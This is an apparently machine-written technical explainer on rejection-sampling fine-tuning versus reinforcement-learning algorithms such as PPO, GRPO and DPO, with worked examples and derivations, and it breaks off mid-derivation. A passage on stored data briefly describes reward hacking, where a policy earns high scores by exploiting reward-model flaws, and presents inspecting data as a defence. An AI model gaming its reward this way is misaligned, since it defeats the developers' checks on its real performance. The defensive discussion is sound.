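# Rejection sampling for training data, compared with changing the policy-optimisation algorithm

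## The basic concepts of filtered fine-tuning and policy optimisation

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) improves a language model using its own outputs. Developers sample many answers to each question in a training set, discard those that fail a check, and train the model to imitate the rest. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm scores every sampled answer and raises or lowers the model's probability of producing it accordingly. Both methods are forms of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a large corpus of text, and both need questions, sampled answers and a way to judge the answers. A team can therefore work on the data, for instance by using a stricter filter or choosing better questions, or on the algorithm that turns scores into updates. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes to the model's improvement.

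### Prompts, rollouts and judges

A prompt is the text that a model receives, such as a mathematics problem. The model answers one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, until the answer ends. One complete answer is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, two rollouts for the same prompt usually differ. The probability of a rollout $y$ given a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Here $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement-learning name for the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

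A verifier checks whether a rollout is correct. For mathematics it can be a short program that compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it can be a set of unit tests. The result determines the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses −1 for a fail, which affects one of the algorithms below. Verifiers also make mistakes, such as accepting a bad output, which is called a false positive. For example, a verifier that checks only the final answer will pass a rollout that reached it through bad reasoning.

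No program can check whether a reply is helpful or well written, so for such tasks developers train a reward model to score quality. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes the standard recipe. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred response higher. The recipe assumes that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

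Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of prompts and responses. For each pair, it adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of every token in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lambert notes that the prompt's tokens usually do not count towards the loss. In ordinary SFT, the responses come from people or from a stronger model. RFT uses the same loss but replaces those responses with filtered rollouts.

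### Measures of a policy

The pass rate is the probability that one rollout from a given model solves a given prompt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts solves it. For independent rollouts with pass rate $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a prompt with a pass rate of 25% has a pass@8 of about 90%.

Two models can have the same mean pass rate on a test but different mean pass@k. Suppose one model has a 25% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a mean pass rate of 25%, but the first has a mean pass@8 of 90% and the second 25%. Training can therefore raise the pass rate while pass@k stays flat or falls, if it makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve and removes its rare successes on others.

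Entropy measures how varied a policy's outputs are. It is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own rollouts, so it is zero when the policy always gives the same output and grows as the policy spreads its probability over more outputs. When entropy is low, the rollouts are nearly identical, so sampling more of them produces little that is new.

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

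$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical, and it is not symmetric. Maximising the likelihood of a dataset, as SFT does, amounts to minimising the forward divergence, with the data as $p$ and the model as $q$. This divergence grows when the model gives too little probability to outputs in the data. Reinforcement learning usually uses the reverse divergence, with the policy as $p$ and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, as $q$. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that the reverse divergence grows without limit when the policy puts probability on outputs to which the reference model gives almost none. Subtracting a multiple of this divergence from the reward therefore discourages degenerate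 text that happens to score well.

### Rejection sampling in statistics and in machine learning

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it refers to a way of drawing samples from a distribution $f$ whose density can be computed but which cannot be sampled directly. Statisticians draw from a simpler distribution $g$ and accept each draw $y$ with probability $f(y)/(M g(y))$, where the constant $M$ is large enough to keep this fraction at or below 1 everywhere. The accepted draws then follow $f$ exactly. The acceptance rule is meant to reproduce a target chosen in advance, and it rejects many draws only because $g$ produces similar values too often relative to $f$.

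Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The current model takes the place of $g$, a reward model acts as the filter, and the target is a distribution of high-quality answers. The analogy is fairly loose, because the target has no explicit density and the filter does not correct for how often the model produces each kind of answer. A verifier passes or fails each rollout, so the accepted rollouts keep the model's own proportions among correct answers. If the model reaches the right answer by one method ten times as often as by another, the first method will be about ten times as common in the filtered set. Keeping the highest-scoring of $N$ rollouts departs further from the statistical method, because changing $N$ changes the distribution of the selected rollouts, whereas in statistical rejection sampling more draws only yield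 more accepted samples.

Lambert also distinguishes RFT from best-of-N sampling, which generates and scores rollouts the same way but returns the best one as the answer and leaves the model unchanged.

### REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and DPO

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the policy's expected reward, $J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$. The obstacle is that a verifier's verdict has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters. REINFORCE, the oldest of the policy-gradient algorithms, gets around this with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which gives

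$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

In practice this means sampling rollouts from the current model (on-policy data) and, for each one, taking the step that SFT would take, multiplied by the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, builds on this form to describe post-training methods in a single framework, and Wang and colleagues extend that framework. Every method adjusts the log-probabilities of tokens, but the methods differ in where the responses come from and in the multiplier on each adjustment. SFT multiplies by 1, RFT by 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and REINFORCE by the reward itself. REINFORCE therefore ignores failed rollouts, as RFT does, when the rewards are 1 and 0, but lowers their probability when the rewards are 1 and −1.

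The REINFORCE estimate is noisy, and subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise. As long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout being scored, the average gradient stays the same, because $\mathbb{E}[b \nabla \log \pi] = b \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b \nabla 1 = 0$. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

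Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains a value model, which predicts the reward still to come from each point in a rollout, and computes an advantage for each token from its predictions. PPO also takes several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. That saves sampling, but the policy drifts away from the older version that produced the batch. PPO measures the drift by the ratio $\rho$ of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, and maximises the average over tokens of

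$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The ratio starts at 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling, making it likelier still brings no further gain and its gradient disappears. For a token with a negative advantage the same happens once it has become 20% less likely. The minimum keeps the gradient alive where the policy has moved the wrong way. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

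PPO takes a lot of memory and compute to train language models. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: policy, reference, reward and value. Usually only the last token receives a reward, which, according to *DeepSeekMath*, complicates training a value model that must be accurate at every token.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does away with the value model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt and computes the advantage of rollout $i$ from the group's rewards:

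$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped term, averages it over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, and subtracts the KL penalty separately, whereas PPO pipelines usually include the penalty in the reward. Because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others in its group, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. DeepSeek drew 64 per question. It also made only one update per batch, in which case $\rho$ is 1 and clipping has no effect. A similar algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), takes the mean over only the other rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation.

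DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs no reward model and, in its original form, no new rollouts during training. It trains on preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse response to the same prompt. The loss is based on how much the probability of each response has changed relative to the reference model. Training raises this relative probability for the better response and lowers it for the worse. Updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Where a verifier exists, a correct and an incorrect rollout make a natural pair. Xiong and colleagues describe an iterative version that draws new pairs from the latest model.

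### Eight rollouts for one prompt

Suppose a policy produces eight rollouts for an algebra problem, and the verifier gives two a reward of 1 and six a reward of 0. RFT trains on the two with a reward of 1 and discards the rest.

GRPO uses all eight. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The upward and downward weights balance, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58 up to rounding. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 would leave both advantages as they are, because the normalisation removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

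The same arithmetic for other outcomes shows how the weights move with the difficulty of the prompt:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Rollouts RFT keeps | GRPO advantage of each correct rollout | GRPO advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | none present |

The policy-optimisation update strongly raises the probability of a rare success and lowers that of a rare failure just as strongly. RFT gives every success the same weight, but easy prompts produce more successes.

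When all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations include a small constant to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) lists this constant among GRPO's parameters. All the advantages are then zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. A KL penalty, if there is one, can still pull the policy towards the reference model. Eight failures also give RFT nothing to train on, but eight successes give it eight training examples.

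GRPO thus learns from rewards only on prompts whose group contains both successes and failures. How often this happens depends on the prompt's pass rate. With eight rollouts per group, all of them fail about 10% of the time when the pass rate is 25%. When it is 1%, they all fail about 92% of the time, so most of the computation spent on that prompt produces no reward signal.

### Two comparisons to keep apart

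Comparing RFT with a policy-gradient algorithm such as GRPO tests what failed rollouts and graded weights add to training on successes alone. Comparing PPO with GRPO, or GRPO with DPO, tests how much the choice of algorithm matters when every candidate already uses failures. The result of one comparison does not settle the other. For example, PPO and GRPO could perform equally well and both still beat RFT. Xiong and colleagues report both comparisons in a single table, which compares RAFT, a form of iterated RFT that samples from the latest model in each round, with REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and iterative DPO.

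RFT and GRPO can differ in more than the update rule. In the experiments in *DeepSeekMath*, RFT sampled once from the starting model and kept only the samples with correct answers, while GRPO sampled from the current model and used scores from a reward model. A performance gap between the two could come from fresher samples, finer-grained scores or the use of failures. To separate out the effect of fresh samples, DeepSeek also ran an online version of RFT, which samples from the current model but keeps the answer filter. Online RFT still differs from GRPO in both its scores and its treatment of failures.

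## How a training set is built from sampled outputs

Teams that use RFT follow roughly the same steps. They choose prompts, sample several rollouts for each one, score the rollouts, select some, remove duplicates, limit how many any one prompt can contribute, and fine-tune on what remains. Then they either stop or sample again from the new model. In his textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in preference fine-tuning. It has no standard implementation, and published recipes differ at almost every step.

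### Prompts, sample counts and temperature

RFT adds new answers to a training set but no new questions, so the choice of prompts limits what the model can learn. According to Lambert, the simplest choice is to reuse the prompts from the earlier SFT stage, although this can cause some overfitting. If a verifier scores the outputs, every prompt also needs a known answer or a set of tests. Much of the early work used public datasets with answers, such as GSM8K (7,473 grade-school training problems) and MATH (7,500 competition problems).

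The number of samples drawn per prompt varies widely. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 for each GSM8K question. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 for each MATH problem and 64 for each problem in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Xiong and colleagues, who sample again after every batch of 1,024 prompts, drew only 4. Drawing more samples produces more of the rare correct outputs, but the compute required grows in proportion.

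Temperature controls how much the samples differ. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software draws from the probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the temperature. A low value concentrates the draws on the likeliest tokens. As $\gamma$ approaches zero the software always takes the top token, which is known as greedy decoding, and further samples only repeat the first. A high value gives more variety and more mistakes. Yuan and colleagues saw both effects with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At a temperature of 0.7 it produced 88.7 correct rollouts per question, but these contained only 2.78 distinct solutions. At 1.0 the correct rollouts fell to 82.4 and the distinct solutions rose to 4.77. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*,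 chose 1.0 for their 96 samples per question.

### Selection rules

Exact answer matching needs one known answer per prompt and takes almost no compute. It suits mathematics and other tasks with short, definite answers. It does not cover the steps before the answer, so Yuan and colleagues also checked each rollout's calculations in Python and discarded rollouts with faulty arithmetic.

Unit tests do the same job for code. The verifier runs each program on test inputs and accepts it only if every result is right, so two programs with no line in common can both be accepted. Someone has to write the tests, though, and a program can pass them but fail on inputs they don't cover.

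For open-ended writing, a reward model scores each output rather than marking it right or wrong, so the team has to decide which scores are good enough. Lambert uses an example with five prompts and four rollouts each to compare two rules, one that keeps the highest-scoring rollout for each prompt and one that keeps the five highest-scoring rollouts from the whole pool.

| Prompt | Scores of its four rollouts | Best per prompt | Best five overall |
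|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Selecting from the whole pool raises the mean score of the training set from 0.76 to 0.78, but prompt 5 drops out and prompt 3 counts twice. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether scores for different prompts are comparable, which they may not be. A reward model learns only from differences between scores for the same prompt, so its zero point is arbitrary and can vary from one prompt to another. A score of 0.6 might therefore be excellent for prompt 5. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) ranks rollouts only within a prompt, partly for this reason, but its rule keeps one rollout even when all of a prompt's rollouts are bad. Selecting from the whole pool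 makes more sense when the prompts are of one kind and the team wants to drop those that the model handles badly.

A team can also keep every output that scores above a fixed threshold, as Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) did for machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. This again assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, and the size of the training set depends on the threshold.

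A team can select rollouts by agreement, without known answers or a reward model. It takes the most common final answer to each question and keeps the rollouts that reached it. Singh and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Huang and colleagues did this for simple mathematics problems. The method suits questions with short answers that a program can compare, and it works only where the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30 of 64 rollouts answer 12 and 20 give the true answer, 15, the team keeps the 30 wrong rollouts and discards the 20 right ones.

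Another option is to write down criteria and have a general-purpose language model judge each rollout against them. This requires no preference data and no known answer. It suits criteria that are easy to state but hard to program, such as whether a summary omits a main point. It requires an extra model run per rollout, and the judge's mistakes end up in the training set.

Some recipes combine a ranking with a threshold. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, train a model to reason about a shopper's history before it predicts the next purchase. They sample several pieces of reasoning from a teacher model and measure how much each one raises the log-probability of the item the shopper bought. They keep the piece with the largest increase, but only if that increase is positive. A graded measure is useful here because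 many pieces of reasoning sound plausible and an exact match on the purchase would be rare.

A rollout can also succeed by luck. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) deals with this in a setting where several models work together and choose between actions such as searching and answering. The method groups rollouts by their sequence of actions, finds the sequences that reliably earn a high reward, and then picks the best rollout that follows such a sequence. This helps filter out lucky guesses, because other rollouts with the same actions tend to fail.

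### Duplicates, caps and the skew towards easy prompts

Many of the selected rollouts are nearly the same. Yuan and colleagues treated solutions as duplicates if they contained the same equations in the same order, and kept only one from each set of duplicates. They counted 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different so that the model would learn that the order can change. For their smallest model, this reduced the number of correct rollouts per question from 53.3 to 5.25. Doubling the number of samples from 50 to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions per question only from 3.94 to 5.25. Where solutions have no equations to compare, teams can use edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) mentions using edit distance this way for mathematical reasoning.

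Filtering also skews the training set towards easy prompts, because a prompt with pass rate $p$ yields $Kp$ correct rollouts on average from $K$ samples. For example, with 64 samples each, three prompts with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02 yield on average about 58, 32 and 1.3 correct rollouts, so the hardest prompt supplies only about 1.4% of the training examples.

A prompt with a 2% success rate may yield no correct outputs in 64 samples, since its pass@64 is only $1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 73\%$. A 95% chance of at least one success would take 149 samples.

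A cap limits how many rollouts each prompt can contribute. Singh and colleagues set theirs at 10. The table gives the average number of examples that each of the three prompts would supply, ignoring duplicates:

| Pass rate of the prompt | No cap | Cap of 10 | Cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57.6 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| Share from the hardest prompt | 1.4% | 6.0% | 27% |

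The cap works only by discarding examples from the easier prompts. With a cap of 10, the hard prompt's share is four times as large, but it still has only 1.3 examples, and the whole set has shrunk by about three quarters. A cap of 1 nearly balances the prompts but discards the alternative solutions that make sampling worthwhile. Getting more training examples from hard prompts requires drawing more samples for them or reusing the few successes. The survey describes a method that up-samples to raise the proportion of successful rollouts for harder questions.

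### Fine-tuning and further rounds

The fine-tuning step is ordinary SFT on the selected rollouts, sometimes mixed with the original human-written answers. In later rounds, the team can fine-tune either the latest model or the original one. Restarting from the original model keeps the progress from earlier rounds, because it trains on the better dataset sampled from the latest model. It also keeps the policy from drifting further from its starting point with every round. Havrilla and colleagues found restarting crucial for the best results. Singh and colleagues found that both options did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a separate coding test.

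Sampling rounds usually stop when accuracy on a validation set levels off. Havrilla and colleagues reached that point after two rounds when they started with a model already fine-tuned on human solutions, and after four when they started without that step. Singh and colleagues saw test accuracy on APPS fall in the second round while training accuracy kept rising, and they suspected overfitting to its 2,342 training problems. On MATH, later rounds still helped a little. To test whether this was only because of the added data, they also ran a single round with three times as many samples. It reached 40.3%, compared with 41.9% after three rounds, so sampling again from the improved model seems to have helped slightly more than taking extra samples from the first one.

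### Expert iteration, STaR, RFT, ReST, ReST-EM and RAFT

The loop of sampling, selecting and imitating is older than its use on language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced it as expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and applied it to the board game Hex. Their expert was a tree search that tried thousands of continuations before each move. A neural network, the apprentice, learned to predict the expert's choices without searching. The network then steered the next search towards promising moves, which made the expert stronger too. In most language-model versions, repeated sampling and a filter replace the search, but *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) again uses tree search as the expert.

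*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses hints to get training examples from problems the model fails to solve. It draws one greedy rollout per problem. If the answer is wrong, it shows the model the correct answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. If the new attempt succeeds, STaR stores it without the hint. Without hints, failed problems provide no training signal, and improvement ends once the model stops solving new ones. However, a model given the answer can attach it to bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues saw a substantial increase in such false positives when they tried hints in preliminary experiments.

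Later methods use failed attempts without revealing the answer. In *Re-ReST* (2024), which trains language models to act as agents, a second model revises each failed attempt, and the revision enters the training set only if it passes the same test. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) join selected wrong attempts to a correct one, with a reflection prompt between them, and train on the whole sequence. They include more wrong attempts for problems where the teacher model makes frequent and varied errors. When the errors are uninformative, the method reduces to plain RFT.

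The name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" comes from Yuan and colleagues, who used a single round of sampling. They sampled solutions from a model fine-tuned on human solutions, added the distinct correct ones to the human solutions, and trained the original pretrained model on the combined dataset. They also pooled samples from several models, which gave more distinct solutions than any one model could.

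ReST (Gulcehre et al.) separates sampling from training. A Grow step samples a dataset from the current policy and scores it. Several Improve steps then fine-tune on that dataset with a rising score threshold, for example 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9, so the policy trains on fewer but better examples. Each Improve step starts from the previous model and uses a lower learning rate. The training data also includes the original human translations, to keep the policy from diverging.

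Singh and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. Because rewards are either 0 or 1, every threshold between them selects the same rollouts, so each round needs only one Improve step. ReST-EM also leaves out the human-written answers and restarts from the original model.

Dong and colleagues' RAFT method works on one batch of prompts at a time. It fine-tunes the current model on the best of $K$ rollouts for each prompt, as scored by a reward model, before sampling the next batch. Because its samples come from a fairly recent model, RAFT is the closest of these methods to online reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues use RAFT with a verifier instead of a reward model.

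| Method | What it keeps | Model that each round trains | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, 2017 | The tree search's choice of moves | A new apprentice | After a set number of rounds |
| STaR | Correct rollouts, some written with a hint | The original | When performance levels off |
| RFT of Yuan and colleagues | One correct rollout per distinct list of equations | The original | After one round |
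| ReST | Rollouts above a rising threshold | The latest | After a set number of Grow steps |
| ReST-EM | Correct rollouts, at most 10 per prompt | The original | After a few rounds |
| RAFT | The highest-scoring rollout per prompt | The latest | When the reward converges |

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Havrilla and colleagues call the whole family of methods expert iteration, and Xiong and colleagues treat RAFT and rejection sampling as the same thing, so an experiment's settings matter more than its label.

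The original benchmark scores are now of historical interest. STaR brought GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. Yuan and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's score on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7% using its own samples, and to 49.3% using samples pooled from several models. ReST-EM raised MATH scores by about 6 percentage points for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

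### Computing cost and stored data

Sampling often takes at least as much computing as training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues list about 10 GPU-hours to sample 100 rollouts for every GSM8K question and 9 to fine-tune. The fine-tuning figure is for the pooled dataset, which holds about 2.6 times as many solutions as that model's own samples provided, so training on its own samples alone would have taken fewer GPU-hours. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they list 4,500 GPU-hours for sampling and 1,200 for fine-tuning. Sampling takes so much computing because the model has to generate tokens one after another, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once, and because most of the rollouts never reach the training set. Both steps take far less computing than pre-training, which took 82,000 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model.

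Sampling is easy to spread over many machines because no rollout depends on another. Anthony and colleagues made the same point about their tree search, which took up most of the running time. *ReST-RL* (2025), which samples and filters data before training with a form of GRPO, identifies the constant alternation between sampling and updating as the main bottleneck of reinforcement learning. Separating sampling from training also saves memory. Dong and colleagues load one model at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four at once.

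A stored dataset can be reused. ReST runs several rounds of fine-tuning on the data from each Grow step, so it doesn't have to sample again for every round. Anthony and colleagues describe a version of expert iteration that trains on all the datasets collected so far. Stored scores also make it possible to compare selection rules without repeating the sampling or scoring. Lambert provides code that samples and scores a set of rollouts once, then trains one model on the rollouts with the highest reward-model scores and another on rollouts chosen at random. If the first model does no better than the second, either the reward model's scores don't separate good rollouts from bad ones or the samples offer too little to choose from.

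Developers can also read the data before any model trains on it. They can count the examples per prompt, look for repeated phrases, and check whether the highest-scoring rollouts are actually good. Gulcehre et al. and Dong et al. both regard this as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. A PPO run can log its rollouts too, but the policy has usually trained on them by the time anyone reads them. However, a stored dataset becomes outdated as the policy changes, because old rollouts no longer show which problems it solves or what mistakes it makes.

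## What the mathematics says filtered training optimises

When a verifier only passes or fails each rollout, RFT and the policy-gradient algorithms follow closely related formulas. Let $C$ be the set of correct outputs for a prompt $x$. The pass rate $p$ is the total probability that the policy gives to $C$, and the identity behind REINFORCE turns its gradient into an average over rollouts:

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y \in C} \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

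Here $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. With $G$ fresh rollouts, the natural estimate of this average is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R(y_i)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

This is both the REINFORCE update with rewards of 1 and 0 and the RFT update when a team keeps every correct rollout. Both methods therefore maximise the mean pass rate, as long as the samples come from the current model. SFT on a pooled dataset divides by the number of accepted rollouts instead of the total number, but this changes the step size by the same factor for every prompt.

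### How each method weights easy and hard prompts

Some implementations average over the accepted rollouts within each prompt, so that every prompt with at least one success counts equally. The expected update is then the average SFT gradient among correct outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \mid y \in C\right] = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

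The policy now climbs the logarithm of the pass rate, which multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $1/p$.

GRPO leads to a different multiplier. Suppose the group is so large that its mean reward equals $p$ and its standard deviation equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the true value for a reward of 1 or 0. The subtracted mean has no effect on the average gradient, as with any baseline, so the expected update is

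$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y)-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive all three results from one scheme, in which each algorithm maximises some increasing function of the pass rate. The functions are $p$, $\log p$ and $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and their slopes are the weights in this table:

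| Pass rate | Sum over correct rollouts: 1 | Average over correct rollouts: $1/p$ | GRPO: $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 3.33 |

Averaging within prompts gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 nine times the weight of one at 0.9, while GRPO gives them the same weight. The weights multiply $\nabla p$, which tends to shrink as the pass rate $p$ approaches 0 or 1. In a toy policy with one parameter $\theta$ and $p = \sigma(\theta)$, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. At pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, this gives updates of size 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for averaging and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for GRPO, so GRPO's update in this toy case is largest on prompts of medium difficulty.

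Capping the number of examples per prompt has much the same reweighting effect as a new normalisation in the algorithm. An uncapped training set corresponds to the plain objective $p$, and a cap of one rollout per prompt brings the objective close to $\log p$.

Ordinary SFT is the case where only one output, the human demonstration $y^*$, counts as correct. The pass rate is then $\pi(y^* \mid x)$, and SFT maximises its logarithm. *GFT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting SFT as a policy gradient with an exact-match reward and a weight of $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$.

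Theorists have not settled how much the choice of function matters. For a single prompt, anything that raises $p$ raises all three functions. For many prompts, a model flexible enough to solve them all would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt, whichever function it was trained on. The functions differ in how they trade one prompt against another when the model can't solve them all, and in the path training takes. Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard losses for classifiers, log loss and hinge loss, and see no reason to prefer any function to $p$ itself. They ran no training experiments, so large differences in training speed remain possible.

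### What changes with eight rollouts

The weights $1/p$ and $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grow without limit as $p$ falls, but real groups are finite. A team that draws $G$ rollouts and skips prompts without a success gets a weight of $(1-(1-p)^G)/p$, which is pass@G divided by the pass rate. The matching objective is

$$\text{pass@1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{pass@2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{G}\,\text{pass@}G$$

This is another way to write the function that Davis and Recht derive. With one rollout, it equals the pass rate $p$, and as the number of rollouts grows, it approaches $\log p$ plus a constant. GRPO's exact weight, with its small constant set to zero, is the expected standard deviation of the group's rewards divided by $p(1-p)$.

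| Pass rate | Average over correct rollouts, unlimited sampling | The same with 8 rollouts | GRPO, unlimited sampling | The same with 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

For very hard prompts, the weights level off at $G$ for averaging and at $\sqrt{G-1}$ for GRPO. To target $\log p$ exactly, a team can keep sampling until it has a fixed number of correct rollouts, but at a pass rate of 0.01, getting four correct rollouts takes 400 samples on average. No weighting helps if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. Davis and Recht say this limit applies to every method of this type.

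### Old samples and the lower-bound view

The derivations so far hold for fresh samples. RFT usually trains for many steps on one stored dataset, and after the first step the policy $\pi$ differs from the policy $\mu$ that generated the data. The update then follows $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[R(y) \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$, which raises the likelihood of the stored successes but is no longer the gradient of the pass rate.

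The difference can affect variety as well as accuracy. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by method A ten times as often as by method B. Training to convergence on the stored successes preserves that ratio. When training uses fresh samples instead, A appears in them more often as it becomes more likely, and it gains faster than B. In a simple policy with a separate score for each output, the ratio keeps growing past ten to one.

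Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, work out how training on old successes relates to the true objective. They begin by rewriting the expected reward $J$ as an average over the old samples, which works if $\mu$ gives some probability to every output that $\pi$ can produce:

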